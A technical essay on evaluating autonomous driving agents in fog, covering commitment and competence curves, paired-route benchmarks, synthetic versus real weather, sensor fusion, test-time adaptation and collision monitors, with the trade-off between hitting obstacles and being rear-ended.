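A single score may not show whether an agent made the right decision, even when no car is following it. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed two parked cars on either side of a road in CARLA and moved them closer together in 12 steps, from a gap of 3.64 m to no gap. The agent's car is 1.84 m wide, so they allowed for the mirrors and a safety margin and counted any gap below 2.30 m as blocked. The four narrowest settings were below this limit. Each agent drove each setting three times.

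| Agent | Driving score, passable gaps | Driving score, blocked gaps | Stops in 12 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 3 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | 11 |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 |
| Expert (PDM-Lite) | 69.9 | 37.8 | 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs and got the highest score on those runs, 52.2. The three agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. An agent that stops in front of a permanent blockage can't finish its route, while one that forces its way through loses about 40% of its points for a collision but can still finish.

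However, agents that drive through don't always score higher than those that stop. BridgeDrive never stopped either, and it scored 36.1, lower than every agent that stopped. The driving score depends on too many other things to show whether an agent decided to stop.

Bulat and colleagues replace the single score with two curves. **Commitment** is the probability that the agent attempts the gap at a given width x. **Competence** is the probability that it gets through without contact. To find the width at which a curve crosses one half, they fit

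P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − x\*))),

where x\* is the crossing point and b sets how steep the curve is. If the outcome flips cleanly from one width to the next, they use the midpoint between the two.

For TFv6, the agent trained on data from the LEAD expert, commitment crosses one half at a gap of 2.82 m and competence at 2.84 m, so it attempts roughly the gaps it can manage. SimLingo attempts every gap, even a completely closed one, but gets through cleanly only from 3.38 m. The distance between the two curves shows where an agent attempts something it cannot do, and a tester needs the same information about driving fast in fog.

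They also calculate a summary called decision accuracy:

½ × (share of clean passes where passing is possible + share of stops where it is not).

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. Bulat and colleagues average this score over the parked cars and two sets of left turns across oncoming traffic, where some gaps between cars are too short to use. The expert scores 0.74, TFv6 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. BridgeDrive's average driving score in the same tests is 71.8, only 3.7 points below TFv6's.

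The left turns show that caution in one situation does not carry over to another. TFv6 stopped at every blocked corridor but waited at only 6 of 29 gaps that were too short. TransFuser++ also stopped at every blocked corridor but never waited at a gap that was too short. So an agent that reliably stops for a visible obstacle may still drive too fast when fog hides it.

Decision accuracy can also hide a loss of caution. When Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot, its accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. It passed through every passable gap without contact, but it no longer stopped at any blocked one. This loss is visible only when the success rates for passable and blocked gaps are reported separately.

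These results come from three runs per setting, so agents with adjacent scores often cannot be ranked with confidence. The thresholds that separate passable from blocked are also a choice. When Bulat and colleagues moved them, the best and worst agents kept their places, but those in the middle changed order.

### Visibility in place of corridor width

The same method could work for visibility. The tester would reduce it step by step while keeping the road and traffic the same. But the labels have to change, because speed is not a yes-or-no decision.

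Take traffic at 90 km/h and the reaction times and braking used earlier. The agent needs about 91 m to stop from 90 km/h, and below 32 m of visibility no steady speed is safe both ahead and behind. That gives three bands:

| Visibility | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| 91 m or more | Keep pace with traffic |
| 32 to 91 m | Slow down, but stay within the range of safe speeds |
| Below 32 m | No safe steady speed, so report the collisions without a label |

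Commitment would be the probability that the agent drives faster than its sight limit, and competence would be the probability that it completes the run without a collision of either kind. A third curve would show how often the agent drives so slowly that an alert follower could not avoid hitting it. An agent that does not slow down for fog has a commitment of 1 at every visibility below 91 m. An agent that slows down too much in fog has a commitment near 0, but its third curve rises.

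Decision accuracy would then be the average of how often the agent keeps pace safely in the first band and how often it chooses a safe speed in the second. An agent that ignored fog would score at most 0.5, and so would one that drove at 60 km/h in all weather.

The boundaries depend on assumptions about reaction time and braking, just as the corridor labels depend on the safety margin. Testers should repeat the scoring with several sets of assumptions, and use each agent's own detection distance where they know it.

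### Changing one thing at a time

To attribute a failure to fog, a tester has to compare drives that differ only in fog. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies this principle in a CARLA benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar element, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. Seven agents that learn from data had an average success rate 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes.

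None of the 17 kinds of change in *Fail2Drive* involves rain, fog or other weather. The closest is a set of partly covered stop signs, one of which has snow on it. *Fail2Drive* therefore offers a method for testing agents in fog, but no results from such tests.

Two of its details would be useful in a fog test, however. The first is that an obstacle blocking the road disappears after 60 seconds, so an agent that stops and waits can still finish the route. This largely removes the advantage that SimLingo gained by driving into parked cars. Blocked roads were still hard for the agents. TransFuser++ sometimes detected the vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

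The second is a group of routes where the agent should not react, for example because the road works are in another lane. There, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% more slowly than on the matching ordinary routes, while the other agents that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined in detail kept a steady speed. A drop in speed with nothing in the way is a direct measure of needless caution. In fog, the tester would have to subtract the slowing that limited visibility requires.

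### How real does the weather have to be?

Paired routes show how a change in the image affects an agent, but the change may not resemble real fog. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared synthetic weather with images recorded around Beijing in real fog and snow. The researchers trained a camera-based detector on clear images and measured how well it found cars, on a scale from 0 to 100.

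The detector scored 7.9 in real fog, but 22.7, 29.9 and 30.6 in synthetic fog from three programs. It scored 38.8 in a fourth program's fog and the same in that program's snow, which suggests that the program left the images unchanged. Real and synthetic scores were much closer in light snow, at 25.2 in real snow and between 21.8 and 31.4 with the first three programs.

A detector that used LiDAR showed the opposite error, scoring 37.6 in real fog and 24.4 in synthetic fog. A simulated test could therefore make a camera-only agent look too good in fog and an agent with LiDAR look too bad. The real and synthetic images show different drives, and the real fog may have been thicker, which could explain part of these differences. The scores are also for detectors, and an end-to-end agent may respond differently.

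Testers can also add synthetic weather to the camera images in a simulator, so that the agent drives using the altered images. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers this for 70 types of driving situation, with snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight at five severities. In a scene with a stationary obstacle, fog reduced a camera detector's score from 0.77 to 0.27, and rain reduced it to 0.09. In a lane-change scene, fog reduced the score only from 0.88 to 0.65, so a test that consists mostly of lane changes would miss much of the danger.

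In a fog or rain chamber, nozzles spray real droplets around a real camera. Chambers are often too short for fast driving, but denser fog can partly make up for the shorter distance. By the contrast law, a car 15 m away in 30 m visibility keeps as much of its contrast as one 50 m away in 100 m visibility. The nearer car is still easier to detect because it appears more than three times as wide in the image. A chamber is most useful for measuring the distance at which an agent first detects a car in a known visibility, because the agent's sight limit depends on that distance.

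Real drives expose an agent to actual road conditions, including spray, dirt on the lens and drivers who follow too closely. But testers cannot choose when fog forms or repeat it exactly, and they cannot leave a stopped car on a public motorway as a test.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic weather on recordings | Whether the plan changes when the same scene looks foggy | Whether the agent recovers from its errors, or how followers respond |
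| Simulated weather | How often an agent collides over thousands of repeatable drives | Whether real fog would affect the network in the same way |
| Fog or rain chamber | How far away a real camera and network detect an object | How the agent drives at speed or in traffic |
| Real drives | Whether the other results hold on real roads with real drivers | The rate of rare collisions, or the effect of visibility alone |

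The methods work best together. A tester can measure the distance at which an agent detects cars in a fog chamber, adjust the simulated fog until the agent detects them at the same distance, and then run thousands of simulated drives. The tester can then use a smaller number of real drives to check whether the agent slows down as it did in the simulator.

### A test that measures both risks

CARLA already has many of the parts such a test needs. The CARLA project says its ScenarioRunner software can change the weather as the agent moves along a route and change the road's grip during a drive. The agent can therefore enter a fog bank at full speed instead of starting in steady fog.

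Each test route is a stretch of fast road with traffic at about 90 km/h. The agent drives every route in clear air and with 100, 50 and 20 m visibility, with everything else kept the same, as in *Fail2Drive*. CARLA sets fog density as a percentage, so the tester has to convert this to visibility in metres. One way is to place a dark board at increasing distances and find where its contrast in the image falls to 5% of its original value.

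In a third of the runs, an unlit car is standing in the lane. It disappears after 60 seconds so that an agent that stops can continue the route. In another third, the road is clear except for something harmless, such as a bright reflection or a shadow. In the rest, there is nothing ahead.

In every run, a faster car approaches the agent from behind. The tester hides the agent's position from this car until it is close enough for a person to see the agent's car or its rear lights. The follower then waits 1.5 seconds before braking at no more than 4 m/s². Its speed comes from measurements of real traffic in fog, such as those from I-77.

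Repeating the runs with followers that see perfectly shows how many collisions happen only because the follower's view is limited. Running a simple reference car that always drives at a safe speed, where one exists, shows how many rear-end collisions even a sensible driver would suffer.

**The counts.** The tester records four things separately:

| Record | Definition |
|---|---|
| Striking collision | The agent runs into something ahead. Record the impact speed. |
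| Collision from behind | A follower runs into the agent, even if the agent is stationary. Record the impact speed and whether the agent had stopped for a real obstacle. |
| Speed difference | How much faster the follower is than the agent when it first sees the agent |
| Needless stop | The agent stops with nothing in its path |

The speed difference is useful because it varies in every run, while collisions are rare. If it is often too large for a following vehicle to handle safely, the tester can recognise the danger before many collisions have happened.

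### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a collision rate of 2% from one of 4%. Two conventions determine the number of runs. At 5% significance, the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. With 80% power, it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

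n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, this gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per condition.

Existing benchmarks are much smaller. With one run on each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, a tester could reliably distinguish a 2% rate only from a rate of about 8% or higher. With 100 routes in each condition, as in *Fail2Drive*, the higher rate would have to be at least about 12%.

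Using the same routes in each condition can reduce the number of runs needed. If every route that ends in a collision in clear air also does so in fog, about 390 pairs are enough. If the outcomes are unrelated, the tester still needs about 1,140 pairs. The runs must also differ, preferably in the traffic, the starting position and the stopped car's position, because repeating a run unchanged may reveal little about how often the first collision happens. Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA run with identical settings and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, but the runs were the same until a collision occurred.

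The test would take considerable but not prohibitive computing time. Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on one graphics card for all seven of their driving agents, or roughly 6 to 8 minutes per run. At that pace, testing one agent with 1,140 runs at each of four visibilities would take three to four weeks.

### Reading the results

Suppose three agents each complete 1,140 runs in 50 m visibility, with these made-up results:

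| Agent | Striking collisions | Collisions from behind | Needless stops | Total collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 40 | 6 | 3 | 4% |
| Timid | 6 | 40 | 150 | 4% |
| Balanced | 12 | 11 | 20 | 2% |

If all the agents finish their routes and every collision counts, the bold and timid agents both get a driving score of 98.3, and the balanced one gets 99.2. The balanced agent collides half as often as the others, but its lead of less than a point is smaller than the usual variation between runs on Bench2Drive. If the timid agent was stationary in half of its 40 collisions from behind, CARLA's code would not count those, and its score would rise to 99.1.

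The tester can also use the separate counts to work out which agent is safer on a particular road. The bold agent hit 40 of the 380 stopped cars it met, or 10.5%, and a follower hit it in 0.5% of all runs. The timid agent hit 1.6% of the stopped cars it met, and a follower hit it in 3.5% of all runs.

Suppose that in 10,000 km of driving in fog on an empty road at night, an agent meets one stopped car ahead and one fast driver behind. The bold agent would have about 0.11 collisions over that distance, and the timid agent about 0.05. On a busy motorway, with still one stopped car over the same distance but a fast driver every 100 km, the bold agent would have about 0.6 collisions and the timid agent about 3.5. The timid agent is safer on the first road but much more dangerous on the second, and no single score from the test could show both.

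## What lowers one risk without raising the other?

Better sensors can lower both risks, because an agent that detects obstacles from farther away can safely drive faster and brake more gently. Rear fog lamps also help, because following drivers see the car sooner. Automatic braking prevents collisions with things ahead, but each false alarm can cause a collision from behind. None of the experiments in this section counted collisions from behind separately, so the conclusions about that risk are inferences.

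### Thermal cameras

In the earlier example with traffic at 90 km/h, no speed was safe from both kinds of collision in 20 m visibility. If another sensor detected obstacles from 45 m away in the same fog, the agent could stop in time from 61 km/h, which is just fast enough to avoid being hit from behind.

A thermal camera records the heat that people, engines and tyres give off, so it works in the dark. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a small network that merges a thermal image with an ordinary camera image. The merged image has the same format as the camera image, so an existing agent can use it without retraining.

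In CARLA tests in dense fog and night-time glare, the success rate of CILRS, an imitation-trained agent from 2019, rose from 52.4% to 86.5% with the merged images. Its collision figure fell from 32.0 to 3.5, and its lane infractions from 4.82 to 0.74. The collision figure is probably a percentage of routes, although the paper's appendix calls it collisions per route.

The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The appendix lists success rates with thermal input for two towns, each in fog and at night, and they range from 91.5% to 96.5%, so they cannot average 86.5%. Still, the agent does far better with thermal input in both sets of results.

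A bigger problem is that CARLA does not simulate heat. Guo and colleagues made their thermal images from the simulator's labels for the kind of object each pixel shows, so the experiment shows how well CILRS drives with a nearly ideal extra sensor. Real thermal cameras usually detect wavelengths of about 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre, similar to the size of many fog droplets, so thick fog weakens their images too. A car parked for hours may also be barely warmer than the road.

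Real thermal cameras add useful information. On real recordings, the merged images raised a standard detector's score from 58.2 to 75.2 out of 100. Those recordings cover a range of conditions, so the result doesn't show how far a thermal camera can see when visibility is 50 m.

### Radar and LiDAR

The evidence for radar comes from K-Radar, a dataset of drives recorded with cameras, LiDAR and radar in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. On this dataset, LiDAR detects cars better than radar in normal weather, but the radar-only detector in *RADE-Net* (2026) beat detectors that used LiDAR, with or without a camera, in almost every kind of bad weather.

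*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), which tests detection with data shared between road users, found a similar weakness. A detector with LiDAR and a camera scored 33 out of 100 in fog because the fog reflected the laser pulses. A detector with radar and a camera scored about 65 in the test's sparse fog scenes.

*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) compared several combinations of sensors on K-Radar and scored each detector from 0 to 100 on how well it located cars.

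| Detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (camera and radar) | 39.9 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| L4DR (LiDAR and radar) | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 53.8 |
| L4DR with RAF (all three) | 82.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 | 63.0 | 60.4 |

According to *RADE-Net*, the high scores in bad weather arise because the number of labelled cars and their distances differ between conditions, not because fog made cars easier to find. Comparing detectors within one kind of weather is therefore more reliable than comparing scores between kinds of weather. Even so, the low scores in sleet and heavy snow fit Park and colleagues' observation that LiDAR and radar often register only a few points on a car in severe weather.

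Adding a sensor can also make detection worse. When snow, rain or fog covered the entire camera image, adding the camera lowered L4DR's score from 59.0 to 55.6, and another detector's from 38.8 to 25.4. RAF is designed to prevent this by estimating how reliable each part of the image is and giving the unreliable parts less weight. With RAF, the two detectors scored 59.0 and 38.4 on the fully covered images, about as well as without a camera. On partly covered images, L4DR improved from 78.4 to 82.1.

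These results may be too optimistic for unfamiliar weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many tests use the same kinds of weather as the training data.

Good detection scores also don't guarantee safe driving. In experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the LiDAR pipeline kept 91% of its usual detections on recordings with a simplified rain filter. On the road, the car still failed at all three filter strengths, drifting wide in a bend once and colliding twice.

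Radar could raise the risk from behind if it causes false braking. Its signals can bounce off other surfaces, so it may show an object where there is none. An agent that brakes for every such echo would avoid more stopped cars but surprise more drivers behind it. Seeing better with radar lowers both risks only if the agent can also reject false echoes.

### Adapting the network while it drives

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network during the drive, without any labelled examples of the new conditions. The method that Fang and colleagues tested repeats the following steps:

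1. It measures how undecided the network's detections are. For a detection with probability q, the measure is −q·log q − (1 − q)·log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1.
2. It takes the previous image and checks where the network planned for the car to be by now. It compares that position with where the car actually is.
3. It adds the two errors and calculates a small change to the network that should reduce the sum. On average, it adjusts only 0.11% of the network's parameters.
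4. It keeps each adjusted parameter within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values, so that mistakes cannot quickly build up.
5. It repeats the position comparison with the changed network. If the error is smaller, it keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it.

The whole process takes about 20 milliseconds per image. In synthetic fog at severity 5, it recovered an average of 57.6% of the position accuracy that six agents had lost and removed 23.3% of the added collisions.

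| Agent | Position error in fog, before and after | Collision rate in fog, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 5.77 m → 3.78 m | 5.38% → 3.15% |
| UniAD | 1.03 m → 1.00 m | 0.32% → 0.31% |
| DistillDrive | 0.63 m → 0.61 m | 0.12% → 0.11% |
| SparseDrive | 0.63 m → 0.62 m | 0.12% → 0.11% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.62 m → 0.58 m | 0.12% → 0.12% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.64 m → 0.63 m | 0.36% → 0.35% |

The percentages make the improvements look larger than they were. Only ST-P3, the oldest agent, improved a lot. The other five had lost little accuracy in this fog, so a gain of 1 to 4 cm is a large recovery in percentage terms. Their collision rates fell by about 0.01 percentage points at most, which is less than one plan in 6,000.

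The method may also work less well on the road than on the recordings. A human drove the recorded car, so comparing the plan with the car's actual position gives the network information about what a good driver just did. When the agent is driving, the car goes roughly where the agent sent it. If the agent fails to slow down for fog, the plan and the position still roughly match, so the comparison does little to reveal the mistake.

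Still, when Fang and colleagues used the method in their closed-loop test with pixel noise, it raised the driving scores of all five agents by 4 to 9 points. TransFuser++ collided on four routes instead of seven. But the test covered only ten routes, and where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the highest-scoring one. They did not run this test with fog.

It is unclear how adaptation would affect the risk of being hit from behind. Making the network's predictions more confident could cause it to miss a faint object, which the agent would then hit. It could also cause the network to mistake a patch of spray for a car, and the agent would brake for nothing.

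Adaptation also takes time to work. In the recorded tests with pixel noise, it brought no improvement in the first five images of a drive. Those images cover about 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels more than 60 m.

### Training on corrupted images

Retraining in advance avoids this delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues made a corrupted copy of each training image, using a randomly chosen filter and strength. On the road, the retrained agent finished all 12 runs with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare or a wet road. The original agent finished only one, on the wet road. In glare it collided every time, twice within the first 14% of the route.

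The retrained agent also kept slightly closer to the reference path in good conditions, deviating from it by an average of 1.02 m instead of 1.18 m. These are large improvements, although the researchers trained and tested the agent on the same street.

For steering, this kind of training should lower the risk of hitting something without making the car brake more often. Because the agent controlled only the steering, the experiment did not test how fast it would drive.

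The same training method could be harmful for an agent that also controls its speed, because the corrupted copy keeps the original driver's action. The recorded steering is still correct, since the road curves the same way in fog. But if the driver did 100 km/h on a clear day, the agent learns from the foggy copy to do 100 km/h in fog. That would reduce false braking but make the agent more likely to hit a stopped car. Developers would have to lower the recorded speeds to match the added fog, or use an expert that slows down in bad weather, as LEAD's does.

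### Recognising a poor view

An agent that knows how far it can see can slow down by the right amount. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this ability with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on the K-Radar dataset. They asked vision-language models, including several built for driving, which objects each sensor could detect, where the objects were and what the car should do. Each model received a camera image and top-down maps of the LiDAR and radar data.

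| Model | What one sensor can see | Which paths are safe | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 72.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 54.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.5% | 60.3% | 99.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (a driving model) | 12.2% | 42.5% | 99.6% |

Twelve of the 15 existing models chose the cautious action more than 90% of the time, but most were poor at judging what a sensor could see. That question has three possible answers (fully, partly or not visible), so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did fairly well, but it had helped refine the questions.

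High scores for caution are only mildly reassuring, because a model that always chose to slow down would probably do well on those questions. On a busy motorway, that model would often surprise the driver behind. To lower both risks, an agent also has to recognise when it can see well enough to keep going.

Yan and colleagues trained their own model, first on questions about normal weather and then on bad weather. Its score for judging safe paths rose from 52.2% to 99.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from the first stage, so the model may mainly have learned how to handle that type of question. Its score for judging what a sensor can see rose from 41.3% to 66.3%, and much of that gain came from the bad-weather stage. This suggests that training can improve a model's judgement of its own view. The models answered questions but did not drive, so we don't yet know whether better judgement leads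 to better speeds.

### Monitors that trigger the brakes

A collision monitor is a second, smaller network that checks the agent's plans. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict whether a plan would bring the car within 1 m of another road user. The monitor uses the agent's internal data about its own plan and nearby road users, and compares the planned path with the paths the agent predicts for those road users.

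The monitor was tested on UniAD in NeuroNCAP, which simulates dangerous driving situations. When the monitor predicted a collision, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there.

| Situation | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary object ahead | 36.6% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 23.7% |

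These are big improvements, and the near-total success with stationary objects is especially relevant to stopped cars in fog. However, every situation in this simulator is dangerous, so braking is nearly always right. None of the three situations tests what happens to a following car, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure how smoothly the car drove.

The researchers measured false alarms on ordinary recorded drives, with the monitor attached to four different agents. When the monitor was set to give one false alarm every two minutes, it detected between 34% and 54% of the episodes in which an agent's plans came too close to somebody. Detecting 71% to 84% meant a false alarm every 30 seconds, and people would not accept a car that brakes to a standstill that often. The researchers note that 50 minutes of recordings is too little to measure a rate low enough for real use,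 such as one false alarm per hour.

The monitor was not tested in bad weather, where it might miss more collisions. In 11% to 21% of the predicted collisions, the agent had not detected the other road user. At a fixed rate of false alarms, a simpler version of the monitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. Fog would probably make undetected road users more common, and a monitor that relies on the agent's own data has little chance of warning about a car that doesn't appear in that data.

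### Lowering the alarm threshold

Suppose a car meets 10 real hazards in 100 minutes of foggy driving. Its monitor can use either of two thresholds, with made-up results that lie within the ranges measured on ordinary drives:

| Threshold | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Low | 8 | 2 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold catches three more hazards and adds 150 false alarms. If one missed hazard in five ends in a collision, the lower threshold prevents 0.6 collisions. If every false alarm stops the car and 1% of those stops lead to a rear-end collision, the lower threshold causes 1.5 collisions. Under these assumptions, the car is safer with the higher threshold.

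The result changes if the car first responds gently. Suppose it slows at 2 m/s² for one second and brakes hard only if the alarm continues. If only 0.1% of false alarms now lead to a collision from behind, the 150 extra false alarms cause 0.15 collisions, and the low threshold is better.

It is reasonable to assume that slowing gently is much safer than braking to a stop. If a car brakes from 90 km/h to a standstill at 6 m/s², the most that the stopping system in NeuroNCAP applied, a driver behind who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs a gap of 64 m to avoid hitting it. If the car instead slows at 2 m/s² for one second, the same driver needs only 2.5 m. Measurements on the M4 showed that many drivers follow more closely than 64 m in fog.

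If the hazard is real, braking gently for the first second lengthens the stopping distance from 52 m to 68 m at 90 km/h. At 77 km/h, the car could brake this way and still stop within 52 m. A monitor with a gentle first response therefore works best in a car that has already slowed down for the fog.

### Driving and stopping so that others can react

Developers can also change how the agent behaves in fog without improving its sensors. The evidence for most of these changes comes from calculations or from crashes involving human drivers.

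| Measure | Risk of hitting something | Risk of being hit from behind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing early and gently | Lower | Lower than with late, hard braking | Calculation only |
| Staying near the speed of traffic | Higher if the agent cannot stop within its sight | Lower | Crash studies of human drivers, mostly in clear weather |
| Rear fog lamps and hazard lights | Unchanged | Lower | Calculated distances for fog lamps, reasoning for hazard lights |
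| Leaving the lane before stopping | Depends on what is beside the lane | Much lower | Reasoning, supported by crashes into stopped cars |
| Not starting the trip | None | None | Operators do this, but its overall effect is unmeasured |

**Slowing early** requires the agent to know about the fog before it gets there. A car braking gently, at 1 m/s², needs 7 seconds and 150 m to slow from 90 to 65 km/h. By day, a camera may see a fog bank from that far away. At night it may not, so a warning from a roadside sensor or a car ahead would help. Very gentle slowing may not switch on the brake lights, which is another reason to have the rear fog lamps on already.

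**Staying near the speed of traffic** means driving near the top of the range of safe speeds, but slowly enough to stop within the distance the agent can see. If the agent went faster to keep up with traffic, it would be unable to stop in time for a person or a car in the road.

**Rear fog lamps** extend that range to lower speeds. In daytime fog with 50 m visibility, they give the driver behind the 80 m of warning calculated earlier. The slowest the agent can drive without being hit by a driver approaching at 90 km/h then falls from 36 to 18 km/h. Stopping in the lane is still unsafe, because the same driver would hit a stationary car at about 61 km/h, compared with 82 km/h without the lamps. The agent has to turn the lamps off when the fog clears, because they can dazzle drivers close behind and make the brake lights harder to notice.

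Hazard lights could warn a following driver that the car has stopped or is unusually slow, which tail lamps alone do not show. If the agent uses them whenever it slows a little, drivers may learn to ignore them. On many cars, hazard lights also override the indicators, so the agent may have to turn them off to signal a lane change.

**Leaving the lane** requires some visibility. An agent that waits until its cameras show nothing can't find the shoulder or check that it is empty. Stopping gently from 65 km/h, at 1.5 m/s², takes 12 seconds and about 108 m, so the agent should start looking for a place to stop while it can still see the edge of the road, preferably with a map that shows where the shoulder ends. The Waymo that stopped near the Golden Gate Bridge had no shoulder to use. An agent in that position might do better to continue slowly to the next exit if it can still see well enough.

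Stopping on the shoulder also carries some risk, because a driver who follows the lights ahead to find the way in thick fog could steer towards the parked car. An exit or a car park is better if the agent can reach it.

**Not starting the trip** removes both risks for the agent's car, and robotaxi operators already suspend service in severe weather. But if the passengers drive themselves through the same fog instead, the danger moves to another car.

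Cancelling trips on foggy days might affect few trips on some roads. On Interstate 77, low-visibility crashes happened on only ten days in five years, although an operator would also have to cancel trips on foggy days that turned out to be harmless. Cancelling trips cannot help a car that is already on the motorway when fog forms. If a whole fleet receives a weather warning, the cars on the road should head for exits and car parks instead of stopping where they are.
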